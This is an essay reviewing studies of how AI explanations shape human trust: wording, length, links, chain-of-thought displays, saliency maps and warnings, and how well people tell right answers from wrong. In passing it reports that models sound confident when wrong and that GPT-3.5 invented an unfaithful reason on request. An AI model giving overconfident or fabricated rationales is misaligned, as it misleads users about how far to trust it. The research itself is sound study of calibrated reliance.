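
Most explanations don't state a confidence level, but readers still judge how far to trust the answer, based on the wording, the length, any links, and whether the explanation is text or a picture. Developers can change all of these without calculating a probability.

Some changes to an explanation make people trust a model more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A simple measure of that ability is the percentage of right answers people accept minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Suppose people accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If a new style of explanation raises both figures by 15 points, people accept more answers but the gap stays the same. The gap grows if the new style raises the first figure and lowers the second.

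### What a model knew and what people thought it knew

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answer with people's estimates of the probability that the answer was correct after they read the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. For multiple choice, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

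In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, along with a model's ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence. The researchers had chosen questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
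|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE): model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC: model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

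On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration was poor mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was also weak, not far above the chance level of 0.5. The models contained much better information about which answers were right, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not significantly better at judging the answers.

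### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. They told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

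People gave higher estimates after long explanations than after short ones, and the lowest after the bare statement. Longer explanations increased trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The wording also had a strong effect, and this effect can be useful if the wording matches the model's confidence. The researchers set cut-offs for each model. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" anything higher. They then kept only the estimates people had made when the wording happened to match. With matched wording, people's calibration improved for all three models, and the gap between their discrimination and the model's own shrank by between about a third and two-thirds.

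These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.20 and AUROC averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The matching was also simulated. Every participant saw wording that often didn't fit the model's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a system whose wording was consistently reliable.

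The instructions to sound unsure sometimes changed the reasons as well as the tone. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. It made up this reason on request, so the explanation was unlikely to be faithful. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, which left the reasons largely unchanged. Matched wording still brought similar improvements, so the made-up reasons can't account for most of the effect.

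On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income task that Zhang and colleagues studied, people could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one.

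Steyvers and colleagues tested only hedges about the answer, not hedges about the explanation, such as "I may not have chosen A for this reason".

### Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but"

Other experiments on hedging have had mixed results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites the 2024 experiment *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* as evidence that uncertain wording can change how much people rely on a language model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) concludes from several such studies that some kinds of information about uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't.

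Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on a language model's unhedged answers, whether or not the wording marked them as certain. The models in the study seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Hedges from such a model would be of little use even to readers who understood them well.

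Models may sound so sure partly because people prefer it. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and Zhou and colleagues found that the people making these choices were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training also favours long, convincing explanations, and that a model that has committed to an answer will tend to continue with text that supports it. If either suggestion is right, explanations will usually sound more confident than they should unless developers correct for it.

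### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations and links to sources help people notice wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations, which gave facts supporting the answer but did not describe how a model had reached it. The sources were three links found by Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each of a person's eight questions had a different combination of a right or wrong answer, an explanation or none, and sources or none.

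| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Gap, in points | −11 | −5 | +5 | +3 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were often more believable than its right ones. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Those increases are too similar to tell apart in an experiment of this size, so the clear effect was an increase in trust. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

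Sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7, so it again increased trust without helping people tell the two apart.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a system that cites worse sources might not bring the same benefit.

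People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. If contradictions do help people notice errors, a developer who removes them without correcting the answers will make the errors harder to spot.

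### Which kinds of explanation create false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on questions that readers could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were right.

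One group of 25 participants saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap, in points | False trust |
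|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 | 44% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% | 15 | 44% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

Compared with the answer alone, every kind of explanation in Palod and colleagues' study reduced false trust and widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full chain of thought produced about the same gap as the two-sided arguments. It led people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to accept fewer wrong ones. The two-sided format would therefore be the better choice if accepting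 a wrong answer is especially harmful.

Even these differences may be due to chance. Overall, people who saw the two-sided arguments judged correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. With about 200 judgments per group, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +16 points, and it should be wider because each person made eight of the judgments.

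Participants' helpfulness ratings show how little people can tell about faithfulness from reading an explanation. Asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written without access to R1's reasoning. They said yes for only 57% of the full chains of thought, the only text R1 had produced while reaching its answer. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

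### Text and images for doctors

Written explanations can also mislead people with relevant training. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, along with findings suggested by an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants saw one block of 20 images with the suggestion alone, one with a text explanation added, one with a saliency map added (a heat map of the regions that mattered to the model), and one with both. Over all the cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy.

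When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked text best and maps least. They also thought the model was 17% less accurate on average with maps than with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions. Text alone therefore increased trust without helping people recognise errors.

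Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is different from faithfulness, since a text can describe an X-ray accurately without describing what the model relied on. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the text was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than without an explanation. The accurate details seem to have made the wrong suggestion more credible. A label saying that the text was probably correct might make this worse unless it also warned that the suggestion could still be wrong.

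When a right suggestion had a comparatively accurate explanation, or a wrong suggestion had a poor one, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a map together than with no explanation. But a doctor can't tell in advance which cases are like this, and losses in the other cases cancelled out the gain.

### Text and charts for patients and students

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of explaining a tool that predicts cancer risk, SHAP charts and occlusion. Occlusion here meant resetting one feature at a time to a healthy value. The occlusion results appeared either as a chart or as sentences. For a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%, one sentence said that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.793%.

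Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students rated the explanations from 0 to 10. Both groups thought they understood the sentences better than the SHAP charts, by 0.80 points for the public and 0.67 for the students. The public also trusted the sentences more, by 0.46 points, but the students showed no clear difference in trust. There was no text version of SHAP, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of text from the effect of the explanation method.

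Participants then chose which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical member of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for occlusion, while a typical student did so about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for occlusion. Only the students' result for occlusion was clearly better than guessing. These figures are converted from the odds in the paper.

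The percentages are easy to misread as shares of the total risk. For the woman in the example, the increases from the five features that raised her risk add up to about 111 points, far more than the risk itself. This is possible because taking away any one of several symptoms greatly lowers the predicted risk.

The experiment shows that a format can make people feel they understand an explanation, and trust it more, without clearly improving their understanding. It did not test whether people could spot wrong predictions.

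### Warnings about a model's limits

Developers can also warn people about a model before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who judged an AI's predictions of whether skin lesions were cancerous. Each of the 15 cases came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw no examples. Three others saw examples where the model was confident, examples where it was not, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

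The warning had limited and inconsistent effects. On some measures, the warned group rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. On a general trust questionnaire, the warning made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people already trusted AI. The researchers detected no difference between showing examples of a confident model and showing examples of an unconfident one. People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

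The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction did. The model did better on some of the five sets of cases than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model was doing.

Much of that 31% could be arithmetic, though. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% will be exactly right about a set where the model is 70% accurate and 20 points off about a set where it is 50% accurate, even if they notice no difference between the two. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The analysis also compared people's average ratings with the model's overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the warning helped anyone tell a right prediction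 from a wrong one.

### What users do in real conversations

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying their judgments. Biswas and Lin instead studied ordinary use, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections, one of conversations people had shared online and one of ChatGPT conversations users had agreed to release.

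In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified these replies as checking, challenging or accepting. If an assistant says that applications close on Friday, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who carries on is accepting. Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of these replies and accepted in the rest. Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the tenth with the most checking and challenging had a combined rate of about 71% or more.

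Relative to accepting, checking was 10% more common after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, and challenging was 4% more common. If 10 users check an unhedged answer for every 70 who accept it, about 11 per 70 would check a hedged one. In conversations about technical problems, checking was 8% more common after hedged answers and challenging was 14% less common. Nobody assigned the wording at random, so users may have checked more because the questions were harder, not because of the hedge.

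Overall, an answer's features were weak predictors of what the user would do next. Predictions from hedges, links and other features had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.59 for predictions from the opening topic, the user's purpose and the stage of the conversation.

The recorded answers also gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% is too high, because a small audit found that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms. The 1.3% may be too low, because the records don't preserve every link that users saw. Even so, many answers sounded as if they had sources without giving any, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the actual sources helped people reject wrong answers.

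The researchers couldn't tell from the logs what users believed. Someone who carries on may be convinced, may doubt the answer but not care enough to ask, or may have looked it up elsewhere. People who stopped replying aren't in the data, although some of them may have left because they didn't trust the answer. The researchers also didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether users were checking the ones that needed it. The labels are uncertain too. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

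The logs don't record clicks either. Kim and colleagues could see when someone in their experiment opened a source and then rejected Theta's answer. In these logs, a user who did the same and moved on to the next question would count as having accepted the answer.
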